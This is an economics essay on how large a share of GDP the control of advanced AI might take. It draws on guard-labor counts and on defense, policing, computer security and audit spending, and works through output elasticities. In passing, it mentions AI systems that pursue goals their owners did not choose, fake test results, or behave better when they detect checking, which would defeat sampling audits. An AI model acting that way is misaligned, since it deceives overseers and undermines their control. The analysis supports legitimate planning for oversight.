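# What Share of Economic Output Controlling Advanced AI Might Require

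## What control spending is and how its share is measured

Advanced AI systems are computer programs that can do long and varied work, such as writing software or running research projects, with little human direction. Their operators must also keep them within limits. People check what the systems produce, other programs monitor what they do, and security staff stop outsiders from stealing or misusing them. This takes labor, computing power and money that could have gone into producing something else. Control spending means the resources used in this way, and the control share is control spending divided by gross domestic product (GDP), an economy's total output. It is an open question how large that share would have to be and whether it would rise or fall as AI systems grow more capable.

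No one appears to have published an estimate of the share of economic output that controlling advanced AI might require. The nearest figure is from Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, which finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most of the scenarios it models. That figure reflects what safety is worth, which can differ greatly from what it costs. For example, a town may value a flood wall at $10 million and build it for $2 million.

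Control spending is hard to measure partly because national statistics have no line for it, or even for AI. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) points out that AI spending is scattered across data processing, cloud computing, software publishing and professional services. Its estimate for the United States assumes an even split of computing power between training models and running them, because the actual split could not be observed. If even that split has to be assumed, there is little hope of measuring the smaller share that goes to checking.

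Even accurate statistics on present spending may understate what control requires. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI research and development needs and what it gets, and notes that companies with the staff and tools for more oversight may still skip it because of cost or negligence. A low control share could therefore mean that control is cheap or that firms are spending too little on it.

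### What counts as control

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto divided human effort into two kinds: producing or transforming goods, and appropriating goods that others have produced. *Guard Labor* (Bowles and Jayadev, 2004) widened the second category to include the work of preventing appropriation, and counted the supervisors, guards, police and soldiers who do that work. It describes these workers as unproductive in the classical economists' sense, though their work can still be necessary. A night watchman, for example, adds nothing to the stock in a warehouse but may prevent its theft.

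Control spending is this kind of effort applied to AI. It guards against appropriation by a thief who copies a model, a customer who uses the model to break into a bank, or the AI system itself, if imperfect training has left it pursuing goals that its owners did not choose. It includes human review of a system's outputs and actions, AI monitors (models that read another model's work and flag what looks wrong), testing before release, and containment (limits on the networks, files and accounts that a system can reach). It also covers ordinary computer security around the model and the salaries of regulators and inspectors.

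Only part of insurance spending counts as control spending. Premiums and claims payments just transfer money, but inspecting clients, pricing risks and settling disputes use up labor and machines. Bowles and Jayadev make the same distinction within firms. An employer can keep workers honest by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, which is a transfer, or by hiring someone to watch them, which uses labor that could have gone to other work.

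Ordinary quality control is harder to separate out, because any producer would buy some of it. A case from American trucking, which Bowles and Jayadev retell, gives a usable test. In the 1980s, trucking companies began to install two kinds of on-board equipment. Trip recorders logged speed and idle time, but the company could read the log only after the truck came back, so the recorders didn't help dispatchers route trucks. They were useful only where drivers' and companies' interests conflicted, since drivers liked to go faster and take longer breaks than the companies wanted. Electronic vehicle management systems also helped drivers and dispatchers coordinate, which would have been worth paying for even if every driver had wanted what the company wanted.

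Applied to AI, the test is how much of the checking would remain if the owner could fully trust the system's aims. Testing new code is quality control, since a software company does it whoever wrote the code, while monitoring a coding agent for signs that it faked its test results is control. Much human review serves both purposes, just as a foreman both watches workers and solves technical problems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which treats human verification as the constraint on growth, is about agents whose work meets every measurable target but misses what people intended. A careful count would give a low figure that includes only the checking due to distrust and a high figure that includes all the checking.

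Control can also reduce an economy's output without anyone spending anything. If a company holds back a finished model for a month of testing, the testers' wages and computing time are control spending, while the month's lost sales are forgone output. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) similarly separates the direct costs of conflict, such as military budgets and physical destruction, from the indirect costs of lost production, investment and trade. The distinction matters because forgone output can raise the control share without any increase in control spending. A ban that shrank the economy, for example, would raise the share by reducing the denominator.

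Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI lab that starts with 50 percent of its computing power in research on stronger models, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. If the lab takes computing power for extra safety research from customers, they lose services at once. If it takes the computing power from research on stronger models, better models arrive later, and the computing power tied up in that research also becomes available to customers later. The same amount of extra safety work can therefore reduce services by different amounts, depending on where the computing power came from. Adding those losses to the cost of the computing power would count part of the burden twice. Safety research is also a borderline case of control spending, since some of it makes models more capable.

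### Three patterns of spending

Three older kinds of protective spending, namely defense, policing and audit, suggest different answers to how the control share will move.

Defense spending depends on the opponent's effort. Skaperdas and Vaidya define conflict as interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that are "adversarially combined against one another". In the simplest version of their model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined spending, so if both double their budgets, the odds don't change and neither side gains from the extra money. Protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service fits this description, as would containing an AI system that was actively looking for ways around its monitors.

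The cost of policing depends on how many agents there are and what penalties they face. *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) describes a public that chooses how heavy punishments are and how much to spend on police and courts, which helps determine the chance of catching and convicting an offender. Heavier punishment can partly substitute for a higher chance of conviction, and vice versa. Someone who would gain $1,000 from a fraud, and who cares only about the average outcome, will hold back if there is more than a 10 percent chance of a $10,000 fine, or more than a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 fine. If gains and penalties stay the same, the cost of policing grows roughly with the number of agents to watch. That matters for AI because copies of a program are cheap to make. It is also unclear what would count as a penalty for a program, so its owner may have to pay the fines.

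Audit spending follows the most favorable of the three patterns because it depends on the sample an auditor needs to reach a given confidence. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish text of the international standard on audit sampling, ties sample size to the assurance the auditor wants and the error rates the auditor can tolerate and expects. For large populations, the number of items has "little, if any, effect" on sample size. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of an AI system's outputs are bad, a checker needs to examine about 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no bad ones, whether the system has produced a hundred thousand outputs or a hundred million.

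Sampling does not always keep audits small, however. When auditors sample by monetary value, the standard requires a larger sample as the total value at stake grows, unless the tolerated error grows in proportion. A society that accepts losses of 1 percent can therefore keep its sample the same size as it gets richer, but it would need a growing sample to hold losses to a fixed $1 billion. Very low tolerances also require many more checks. Lowering the 1 percent in the example to one in a million raises the number of checks from 300 to about 3 million. A random sample is also informative only if the outputs in it resemble the rest. If an AI system could tell when it was being checked and behaved better then, auditing would become a defense problem again.

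### How the share changes as output grows

A single number can summarize which way the control share is heading. Call it *e*, the output elasticity of control spending: the percentage by which control spending grows when output grows by 1 percent. If *e* stays constant, control spending *C* follows output *Y* according to

C = k × Y^e

where *k* is a constant. (The exponent of a power function is its elasticity, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note in a different setting.) Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the control share:

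C / Y = k × Y^(e − 1)

If control spending is proportional to output raised to the power *e*, its share of output rises when *e* is above 1, falls when *e* is below 1 and stays the same when *e* is 1. For example, if an economy with an output of 100 spends 2 on control and its output then grows to 1,000, the share changes from 2% to 2% × 10^(*e* − 1).

| Elasticity *e* | Control spending after the rise | Control share after the rise |
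|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 12.6 | 1.3% |
| 1.0 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 1.2 | 31.7 | 3.2% |

Auditing with a fixed percentage tolerance has an elasticity close to the one in the top row. Policing has an elasticity near 1.0 if the number of agents grows in step with output and each agent needs the same attention. Defense has no elasticity of its own because its spending grows at the same rate as the opponent's. All of these values may change over time, and an elasticity above 1 cannot hold forever because the share would eventually pass 100 percent.

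Elasticity matters at least as much as today's share, because two economies that both spend 2 percent now can later spend very different shares. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race between AI capabilities and oversight in which a constant share of labor goes to oversight. It reaches the related conclusion that the returns to oversight research, and the rate at which its problems get harder, "deserve measurement alongside its budget". Those quantities describe what the money achieves rather than how much there is, which is what *e* describes.

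Falling prices make *e* harder to interpret. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of running AI models at a fixed level of performance has been falling by about 94 percent a year, so the same budget buys roughly sixteen times as much a year later. Spending on AI monitors could therefore grow more slowly than output while the amount of monitoring grew much faster. The saving would be smaller if a monitor had to be nearly as capable as the system it monitored, because prices for the newest models have not had time to fall.

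### Shares of different things

Most published figures that look like control's share of GDP are shares of something else. Bowles and Jayadev, for example, found that roughly one in five American employees does guard labor, which is a share of workers. Converting it to a share of GDP requires knowing what those workers earn and how much of GDP goes to wages. If 5 percent of workers did control work at average pay, and wages made up 60 percent of GDP, their pay would be 3 percent of GDP, before counting any equipment.

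Monitoring likewise adds a smaller percentage to the total cost of a product than to the cost of running the AI system used to make it. If running the system accounts for a tenth of the product's cost, and monitoring adds 20 percent to the cost of running it, monitoring adds 2 percent to the cost of the product. Adding up such costs across firms can count some spending twice. For example, if a bank pays a monitoring company, and that company pays for computing power, the bank's payment already includes the cost of the computing power.

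Shares of computing power need the most care, because a large share of computing power can be a small share of GDP. Gan's starting point of 5 percent for safety research is a share of one lab's computing power. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the United States spent about $219 billion on AI computing in 2025. Five percent of that would be $11 billion, or about 0.04 percent of an economy of roughly $30 trillion. Even if every AI chip in the country had been used only to check other work, the computing would have cost about 0.7 percent of GDP. If control spending in 2025 had been much above that share, most of it would have had to go to people and conventional security.

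Gan also cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and OpenAI's 2023 pledge to put 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then into work on aligning superintelligence. Because the pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, its share of OpenAI's total would fall as the total grew. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the physical amount of AI computing in the United States grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. If OpenAI's supply grew at that pace, the pledged amount was only about 2 percent of its 2025 supply.

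GDP is also an imperfect denominator because AI capability and economic output can grow at very different speeds. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that in 2025 American spending on AI computing rose by about 142 percent, the physical amount of computing by about 214 percent, and AI output adjusted for quality by more than 2,000 percent. Yet the whole AI sector, at about $250 billion, was similar in size to the revenues of the country's passenger airlines. Most AI output is used to make other products and is counted only as part of their final price, and falling prices offset much of the gain in quality. The quality adjustment also relies on benchmark scores, which may overstate usefulness. Cunningham and colleagues describe a further possibility, a narrow acceleration in which AI gets rapidly better at improving AI but not much better at the broader tasks that affect GDP.

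This matters because the need for control may follow capability more closely than it follows output. Suppose that each 1 percent gain in capability raises control spending by 0.6 percent and output by 0.3 percent. Then *e* is 0.6 divided by 0.3, or 2, and the control share rises quickly even though control spending grows more slowly than capability. If the same gain in capability raised output by 0.9 percent, *e* would be about 0.67 and the share would fall, even though control would be just as difficult. How much capability gains raise output is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on this. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over the next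 three years.

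## How many people already work at guarding and supervising others

Societies already spend a great deal on controlling people, whose aims can differ from those of their employers or governments. Bowles and Jayadev tried to count everyone involved in this work in the United States. They found about a quarter of the labor force on their widest definition and about a fifth of employees on a narrower one. The count is a useful benchmark for AI because it includes supervision inside firms, which police and military budgets leave out. It is disputed, mainly because most of the people counted are supervisors, who also do much other work.

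### How the count works

Bowles and Jayadev modeled an economy in which owners hire workers, pay supervisors to watch them and rely on the government to protect their property. They then looked for the model's guarding roles in American employment statistics. They included supervisors, private guards, police, court and prison staff, military personnel, the Defense Department's civilian employees and workers who make military equipment, as well as prisoners and the unemployed. They would have added the makers of locks, security systems and privately owned guns, but had no data on them.

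Supervisors were the hardest group to identify. The main source was the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government catalogue of more than a thousand jobs. Its codes show whether a job deals mainly with people, data or things, and what the worker does with them. Bowles and Jayadev counted a job as supervisory if its code showed that the worker dealt mainly with people and supervised them. In 1979 such jobs made up 11.7 percent of the labor force.

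They checked this figure against surveys that asked workers about their authority over others. In 1980, 19.7 percent of the labor force had more than one subordinate and decided what those people did, how they did it or how fast. The share who could affect their subordinates' pay, promotion or dismissal was 15.4 percent, and 10.6 percent had both kinds of authority. The last figure is close to the 11.7 percent from the job descriptions, though requiring only the first kind of authority would have nearly doubled it. Job titles also don't reliably show who supervises others. More than half of professionals and technicians reported supervisory authority, while 15 percent of managers did not.

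Bowles and Jayadev counted people who fit two categories, such as supervisors of prison guards, only once, as supervisors. They did the same with military supervisors in the American figures, so the military category leaves out part of the chain of command. To keep recessions from inflating the total, they used peak years of the business cycle, and for 2002 they used the unemployment rate from 2000.

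Bowles and Jayadev included prisoners and the unemployed, who do no guarding, because they are part of what makes punishment work. Dismissal is a serious threat only if a new job is hard to find, and the threat of prison deters theft only if some thieves are imprisoned. This is a reasonable argument for counting some of the unemployed, but people are also out of work for reasons unrelated to discipline, such as moving between jobs.

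### The American figures since 1890

The full count of guard labor rose from 6.0 percent of the American labor force in 1890 to 26.1 percent in 2002. The table shows the total without supervisors, and then without supervisors or the unemployed, recomputed from Bowles and Jayadev's figures for each group.

| Year | Full count | Without supervisors | Without supervisors or the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
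| 1890 | 6.0% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| 1929 | 6.9% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| 1948 | 18.9% | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| 1966 | 20.9% | 11.0% | 6.5% |
| 1979 | 23.4% | 11.7% | 5.0% |
| 1989 | 24.9% | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| 2002 | 26.1% | 10.4% | 5.6% |

Supervisors made up 15.7 of the 26.1 percentage points in 2002. Without them, the share only doubled between 1890 and 2002, and it was slightly lower in 2002 than in 1966. Excluding the unemployed as well leaves 5.6 percent. That still includes prisoners, so the people employed as police, guards and soldiers, or in the courts, prisons and arms factories, were probably about 4 percent of the labor force. Hart-Landsberg (2014) gives a total of 5.2 million guard workers in 2011, about 3.4 percent of a labor force of some 154 million. That total is too small to include supervisors.

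The fourfold rise also depends on a doubtful stretch of the series. The figure for supervisors jumps from 1.4 percent in 1929 to 9.8 percent in 1948, and between those years the source changes from the census category of managers and administrators to the job descriptions. *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970* (Wallis and North, 1986) provides an independent check, since it tabulates managers and foremen from census data. Its numbers come to about 6 percent of workers in 1900, 8 percent in 1930 and 10 percent in 1950. The 1950 figure is close to Bowles and Jayadev's for 1948, but the 1930 figure is about six times theirs for 1929.

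The gap is partly because Wallis and North include proprietors, many of whom had few or no employees. Still, if the true share of supervisors in 1929 was near 8 percent, total guard labor was about 14 percent of the labor force rather than 7, and it has roughly doubled since. The figures after 1948 show the trend more reliably.

Military employment moved differently from supervision, falling from a peak of 5.4 percent of the labor force in 1966, during the Vietnam War, to 1.5 percent in 2002, a decade after the Cold War ended. The economy grew a great deal over those years, so the decline is consistent with defense depending on the opponent's effort rather than on output. The share of police, prison officers and security guards who worked for private employers rose from 28 percent in 1890 to 47 percent in 2002.

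In a more recent count, *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, Petach and Wilson (2024) found that guard labor kept rising, from 19.5 percent of the labor force in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017. They count only people employed in occupations devoted to "labor extraction", meaning getting work out of other people, which excludes prisoners and the unemployed. Their total is still higher than Bowles and Jayadev's, so they must class more occupations as guard labor, and the two series should not be joined.

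Petach and Wilson compared commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, that share the same national laws. Guard labor was more common where household incomes were more unequal and measures of racial animosity were higher, and less common where more workers belonged to unions. They also found that an increase in the share of supervisors lowered other workers' wages, which fits the idea that employers can use supervision in place of higher pay.

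### Differences between countries

Bowles and Jayadev also compared seventeen rich countries. They lacked comparable figures for police and private guards, so they counted only supervisors, soldiers, prisoners and the unemployed. Around 2002, the total ranged from a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to more than a fifth in the United Kingdom and the United States. Spain and Greece were also near the top, but mainly because of unemployment. The United States had less than half as much unemployment as either country and 50 percent more supervisors.

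Sweden had the smallest share of supervisors, at 4.4 percent, and the United States had three times that share. American work probably isn't three times as hard to check. Differences in what countries produce don't explain much of the variation either, at least in the one data set where Bowles and Jayadev could test this, a survey of 626 manufacturing firms in five African countries. Zambian firms had two and a half times the share of supervisors that Ghanaian firms in the same industries had. If policing costs depend on the number of agents and the attention each one gets, these figures suggest that the attention can vary by a factor of two or three for much the same work.

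Rich countries with more income inequality tend to have more guard labor. Among eight of them, the correlation between the two was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and including the other rich countries did not change the basic result. Almost all of the correlation came from supervisors. In a 2008 chapter, Bowles and Jayadev suggest that continental European welfare states may need less guard labor because they make larger social transfers and pay higher wages. In 2004, they had warned that none of their correlations establishes a cause, since almost everything correlated with guard labor could also be affected by it.

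Geloso and Kufenko (2017), in *Inequality and Guard Labor, or Prohibition and Guard Labor?*, propose prohibition as a different cause. People who trade in illegal drugs cannot take their disputes to court, so some settle them by violence. Geloso and Kufenko cite the economist Jeffrey Miron's estimate that drug and alcohol prohibition accounted for between a quarter and three quarters of the American homicide rate. They argue that the violence and the policing that goes with it reduce trust in the wider society, so ordinary firms hire more guards and watch their employees more closely.

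To test this, Geloso and Kufenko compared the fifty states and the District of Columbia in 2013. They excluded law enforcement from their measure of supervisory labor so that drug enforcement would not be counted on both sides of the comparison. States that spent 1 percent more per person on drug enforcement had 0.42 to 0.49 percent more security guards per inhabitant. Inequality had a statistically significant effect with only one of the six measures they tried. But with that measure, a typical difference in inequality was associated with a 20 percent difference in guards, compared with 13 to 15 percent for a typical difference in drug enforcement.

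Prohibition therefore predicts the number of guards more consistently than inequality does, but it explains much less about the number of supervisors, who make up most of the count. The effect on supervisors as a share of the workforce was about a sixth as large and only weakly significant, and the effect on supervisors per inhabitant was not significant. A comparison of states in a single year also cannot rule out that places with more crime spend more on both drug enforcement and guards. The published version, *The Demand for ‘Guard Labour’* (2017), describes its argument as one that "complements and moderates" the link with inequality.

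### What supervisors and neighbors do

The most damaging objection is that supervisors contribute to output. Econlib (2007) points out that they are the largest group in the count, so describing guard labor mainly as police, guards and soldiers is misleading. It also argues that if supervisors added nothing to output, firms could profit by doing without them, and workers could do better by becoming their own bosses.

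The second part of this objection misreads Bowles and Jayadev. In their model, supervision makes people work harder, so a firm that stopped supervising would produce less. The first part is harder to answer, because supervisors also train people and solve problems. Bowles and Jayadev suggest this as a reason why supervisors outnumber the unemployed by more in richer countries. If supervisors spent half their time on such work, guard labor excluding prisoners and the unemployed would fall from about one worker in five to about one in eight.

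The count also misses unpaid enforcement. Bowles and Jayadev suggest that the United States may have more guard labor than Switzerland partly because an American kept awake by a party is more likely to call the police than to call the neighbor. In a 2007 article that Econlib quotes, they remark that jaywalkers in Germany have more to fear from other pedestrians than from the police. Earlier societies relied more on gossip, ostracism and punishment by the group. Some of the growth in guard labor may therefore be work that has passed from ordinary people to specialists, and people in a country with few guards may still spend a good deal of unpaid time keeping order.

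### The wider count and what to subtract from national income

Wallis and North's count is much broader because they wanted to measure transaction costs, the costs of making exchanges. For a producer, these are the costs it would not have if it were selling to itself. The count includes all the resources used in trade, finance, insurance and real estate and, in other industries, the pay of managers, foremen, inspectors, clerks, lawyers, accountants, sales staff and guards. These occupations made up 15 percent of all workers in 1900 and 38 percent in 1970. Clerks were the largest group, while guards and police were only about 1 percent of all workers.

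This transaction sector grew from about 24 percent of output in 1870 to 47 percent in 1970, according to *Should Transaction Costs be Subtracted from Gross National Product?* (Wallis and North, 1988). Inflation-adjusted output grew about 31-fold over the same century. Together these figures imply an output elasticity of about 1.2, though nearly all of the rise in the share came before 1950. Petach and Wilson's figures imply a similar elasticity if guard workers' share of output moved in line with their share of the labor force, since the American economy grew roughly eightfold between 1950 and 2017. Neither estimate isolates control, but in both, coordinating and supervising grew somewhat faster than output.

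Wallis and North considered all of this work productive, because buyers and sellers pay for it only when they expect to gain. They included police and guards, though they were unsure whether protection is a transaction cost. A castaway who locks his door against a clever monkey has made no exchange with anyone, so the lock is hard to call a transaction cost. They could not say whether a lock against a human intruder in Manhattan is one.

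If guarding only preserves what a society already has, it may make sense to treat it like the upkeep of machinery. Economists subtract the wear on buildings and machines from gross income to find how much a country can consume without running down its capital. Bowles and Jayadev propose subtracting the cost of maintaining institutions too. If guards and supervisors made up a fifth of employees and earned average pay, and pay made up 60 percent of GDP, the deduction would be 12 percent of GDP, compared with about 10 percent for wear on capital. It would also change the ranking of countries by income, because the United States would lose more than most.

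Wallis and North had already considered a related adjustment, subtracting transaction services from output, and found little need for it. Most transaction services are inputs to other products, so the national accounts do not count them as separate final goods. Subtracting the whole transaction sector would lower American growth between 1870 and 1970 from 3.50 to 3.18 percent a year, but subtracting only the part the accounts treat as final goods would lower it to 3.43 percent.

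GDP already leaves out what private guards could have produced in other work, which weakens the case for deducting their pay from it. Suppose a firm has nine workers who each produce goods worth $100 a day and one guard who could have done the same. The firm produces $900 a day instead of $1,000, so deducting the guard's pay would count the loss twice. The case for deducting the pay of police and soldiers is stronger, because GDP includes it as part of the government's output. A company's monitoring of its own AI systems would count like private guarding, whereas a public AI inspectorate would add to measured GDP.

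### Which categories have a counterpart in AI

The comparison is clearest for supervisors, who correspond to the people who review AI systems' work and the AI monitors that flag suspicious actions. Private guards correspond to computer security staff, and police and courts correspond to the regulators and investigators who would deal with violations. The military's counterpart is narrower and mostly protects models from foreign governments.

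The comparison with AI should leave out prisoners and the unemployed, who reduce output because they could be producing and are not. An AI system has no wage to lose, and when its operator withdraws it, its chips can run something else. The relevant range is therefore from about 4 percent of workers, without supervisors, to about 20 percent with them. At average pay and the same wage share as before, that would be 2.4 to 12 percent of GDP. The lower figure is probably too high, because guards earn less than average. The Center for American Progress' *Low Standards Hurt Security Officers' Ability To Make Ends Meet* reports that the United States had 1.2 million security officers in 2023 and that their median wage in 2022 was $17.03 an hour, 29 percent below that of private-sector workers. At that wage, full-time work by all of them would cost about $42 billion a year, or 0.15 percent of GDP.

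These are the costs of controlling people, who also face their neighbors' disapproval and mostly follow rules they grew up with. AI systems may have learned some of the same norms in training, but their operators cannot yet rely on that, so AI may need more paid checking. Counting workers would also miss much of the cost of controlling AI. Bowles and Jayadev could not include the workers who make security systems or truckers' trip recorders. Such equipment supplements human supervision of people, but computer programs can do much of the supervision of AI, and their cost appears in spending on chips and electricity instead of in employment figures.

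## What societies spend on defense, policing, security and audit

Unlike counts of workers, spending figures include equipment, and governments publish many of them as shares of GDP. The world spends about 2.5 percent of its output on defense. European Union governments spend about 1.4 percent of GDP on police, courts and prisons. Computer security and company audits each cost less than 0.2 percent of output. As economies grew, some of these shares fell and others rose.

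The elasticity behind such a change follows from the formula for the control share. If a category's share of GDP moves from *s₁* to *s₂* while output grows from *Y₁* to *Y₂*, then

e = 1 + ln(s₂ / s₁) / ln(Y₂ / Y₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the share doubles while output quadruples, for example, *e* is 1.5, and if the share halves, *e* is 0.5. The calculation needs output adjusted for inflation, because rising prices increase spending and output alike and so push the estimate toward 1.

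### Defense

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates that world military spending was $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5 percent of world GDP, the highest share since 2009. Among the forty countries with the largest military budgets, only Mexico, at 0.7 percent, and Switzerland, at 0.8 percent, spent less than 1 percent of GDP. The United States spent 3.1 percent, Saudi Arabia 6.5 percent, Russia 7.5 percent and Algeria 8.8 percent. Ukraine, which was fighting off a full-scale invasion, spent 40 percent.

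Threats explain most of the large changes. Ukraine had spent only 3.7 percent of GDP in 2016. Germany's spending more than doubled in real terms between 2016 and 2025, and almost none of the increase came from economic growth, since spending rose from 1.1 to 2.3 percent of GDP. Rivals also tend to raise their budgets together. SIPRI attributes the spending of both Morocco and Algeria largely to the tension between them. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, and that year India's spending rose by 8.9 percent and Pakistan's by 11 percent.

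Elasticities from short periods are unstable. Between 2016 and 2025, world military spending grew by 41 percent in real terms while output grew by about a quarter, an elasticity of roughly 1.5. China's spending rose by 62 percent but stayed at 1.7 percent of output, so its elasticity was about 1. The American elasticity was about 0.5. Part of the American decline is due to accounting, because SIPRI counts financial military aid in the donor's budget and the United States approved no new supplementary funds for Ukraine in 2025.

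A different problem with longer series is that the trend depends on the starting year. The US Census Bureau's *National Defense and Veterans* (2003) gives American defense spending as 1.7 percent of GDP in 1940 and 37.9 percent in 1944. The share fell to 3.5 percent by 1948, rose to 14.2 percent in 1953 with the Korean War, and then fell to 3.0 percent in 2000, with interruptions for Vietnam and the build-up of the 1980s. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) uses a different measure, on which the share exceeded 40 percent in both 1943 and 1944.

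American output grew about tenfold between 1940 and 2000, so the rise in defense's share from 1.7 to 3.0 percent implies that defense spending had an elasticity of about 1.2 with respect to output. Starting in 1953 instead gives an elasticity of about zero, because output grew nearly fivefold by 2000 while the share fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, leaving real spending roughly unchanged. Neither estimate is good evidence of how growth affects defense spending. The 1940 comparison is between two peacetime years, but the country took on commitments around the world in between, and the 1953 comparison starts during a war.

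The share of world output spent on defense has fallen over the long run. Brewminate, a history website, puts it at 6 percent of GDP in 1960 and just over 2 percent in recent years. Output grew roughly sevenfold over that period, which implies that the elasticity of defense spending with respect to output was about 0.5. The choice of starting year affects this estimate too, since 1960 was in the middle of the Cold War.

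The same American series helps explain why soldiers became a much smaller part of the labor force. The United States had 3.6 million people on active duty in 1953 and 1.4 million in 2000, but real defense spending was about the same in both years, so spending per soldier was two and a half times as high in 2000. A count of soldiers alone would have shown the defense effort shrinking by more than half. The St. Louis Fed suggests that better equipment and higher incomes may explain the long rise in spending per soldier.

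Official budgets also leave out some costs. Skaperdas and Vaidya mention intelligence, the long-term care of veterans, and civilian research that in practice serves the military. In the United States, veterans' programs cost $47 billion in 2000, which would have added about a sixth to the defense budget.

Governments sometimes set defense spending as a share of GDP. In 2025 the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP on defense and security by 2035, with at least 3.5 percent going to the military. Once a country has reached such a target, its spending changes in proportion to GDP (an elasticity of 1), whatever happens to the threat. Targets also encourage governments to relabel other spending as defense. SIPRI mentions a reported attempt by Italy to count the cost of a bridge to Sicily as military-related spending.

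### Police, courts and prisons

Eurostat's *Government expenditure on public order and safety* (2025) reports that EU governments spent 1.7 percent of GDP in this area in 2023. Police accounted for 0.9 percent, courts for 0.3 percent and prisons for 0.2 percent. Most of the rest went to fire services, which have little to do with control.

The total share has fallen slightly. It was 1.9 percent in 2012, according to a Eurostat publication listed in European Sources Online, and 1.8 percent in 2015, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary spends above EU average on public order, safety*. The EU's output grew by somewhat less than a fifth between 2012 and 2023, so the elasticity of spending with respect to output was about 0.3. This estimate is weak because the published shares are rounded, which would allow anything from 0 to about 0.7, and because the EU's membership changed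 during the period.

An elasticity well below 1 is plausible for policing in the EU, where the population hardly changed and output grew mainly because each person produced more. The cost of policing should grow with the number of agents to watch, and a more productive worker does not need more policing. AI output could instead grow through more copies of the same systems, which would bring the elasticity closer to 1.

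Staff pay limits how far public order spending can fall as a share of output. EU governments spend 69 percent of their public order budgets on staff, and the pay of police officers and judges tends to rise with everyone else's. In a country with a constant population, keeping the same number of officers and raising their pay in line with output per person would hold the share steady.

Across Europe, poorer countries generally spend larger shares of GDP. Romania spent 2.7 percent in 2023 and Bulgaria and Latvia 2.6 percent, compared with 0.9 percent in Denmark. This also fits an elasticity below 1, though these countries differ in much besides income. Ireland had the lowest share in the EU, at 0.8 percent, down from 1.1 percent in 2015, but its GDP includes large profits that foreign companies book there. Profits that have little to do with local policing can therefore lower a country's measured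 share, and a few very profitable AI companies could similarly lower a measured control share.

Policy can raise spending even when crime is falling. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a finding that American state and local governments increased spending on prisons and jails about three times as fast as spending on schools between 1979–80 and 2012–13. American crime rates fell by almost half between the early 1990s and 2012, so more crime cannot explain the later part of that increase. Longer sentences and stricter drug laws are likelier causes. In Becker's terms, governments chose heavier punishment, and prison is an expensive form of it. Fines would have moved money from offenders to the state while using little labor.

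### Private guards and computer security

Private guards add little to the total, since their wages are about 0.15 percent of American GDP, excluding equipment and their employers' other expenses.

Spending on computer security is now about as large relative to output and has grown far faster. Gartner (2025), a research firm, projected that organizations worldwide would spend $213 billion on it in 2025, up from $193 billion in 2024. That is about 0.18 percent of the world GDP implied by SIPRI's figures. The total covers network security, software and services, so it appears to omit the salaries of companies' own security staff.

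In 2014 the figure was $71.1 billion, according to Gartner (2014), or about 0.09 percent of world GDP. The share therefore doubled in eleven years while real output grew by roughly a third, which implies an elasticity above 3. Some of the increase may come from changes in what Gartner counts, but spending also grows faster than the world economy within each forecast. Gartner (2017) forecast 7 percent growth that year, to $86.4 billion, and the 2025 forecast puts growth at 12.5 percent in 2026.

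Gartner's explanations for the growth in security spending fit all three patterns of protective spending. Rising threats increase spending as they do in defense, since attackers and defenders both buy better tools, and Gartner expects both sides' use of AI to increase it further. Regulation increases spending as it does in audit. The effect of moving to cloud computing is closer to policing, because the move creates more systems and connections to watch.

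Such a high elasticity cannot last long. At a value of 3, a tenfold rise in output would increase the share a hundredfold, from 0.18 to 18 percent of GDP. The past decade more likely reflects a catch-up, in which businesses began to properly protect their work only after moving much of it onto computers. Spending on AI control could go through a similar phase, growing several times as fast as output for some years because it starts from almost nothing.

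### Audit

External auditors check that a company's accounts are accurate. The International Federation of Accountants' *Audit Fees Survey 2022* compared auditors' fees with company revenue from 2013 to 2020. Fees averaged 0.38 percent of revenue for companies in the Russell 3000 (a broad index of American shares), 0.29 percent in Canada and 0.13 percent in Europe.

These averages weight all companies equally, and small companies pay much larger shares of their revenue. In the American group, the fee averaged 0.69 percent of revenue for companies with a market value below $300 million and 0.06 percent for the most valuable 5 percent of companies. The economy-wide cost is therefore closer to the lower figure. Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026) puts total audit fees for companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission at $18.7 billion in fiscal year 2025. That is about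 0.06 percent of American GDP, although the total includes some foreign companies and leaves out audits of private companies.

Larger companies spend a smaller share of revenue on audits because much of the work is fixed, and because the sample an auditor needs grows more slowly than the number of transactions. In FERF's *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value*, a survey of finance executives, companies with revenue of $1 billion to $5 billion paid 0.116 percent of it in audit fees, and larger companies paid 0.057 percent. If typical revenues in the two groups are $2.5 billion and $15 billion, the larger company has six times the revenue and pays about three times the fee, $8.6 million instead of $2.9 million, so the elasticity of fees with respect to revenue is about 0.6.

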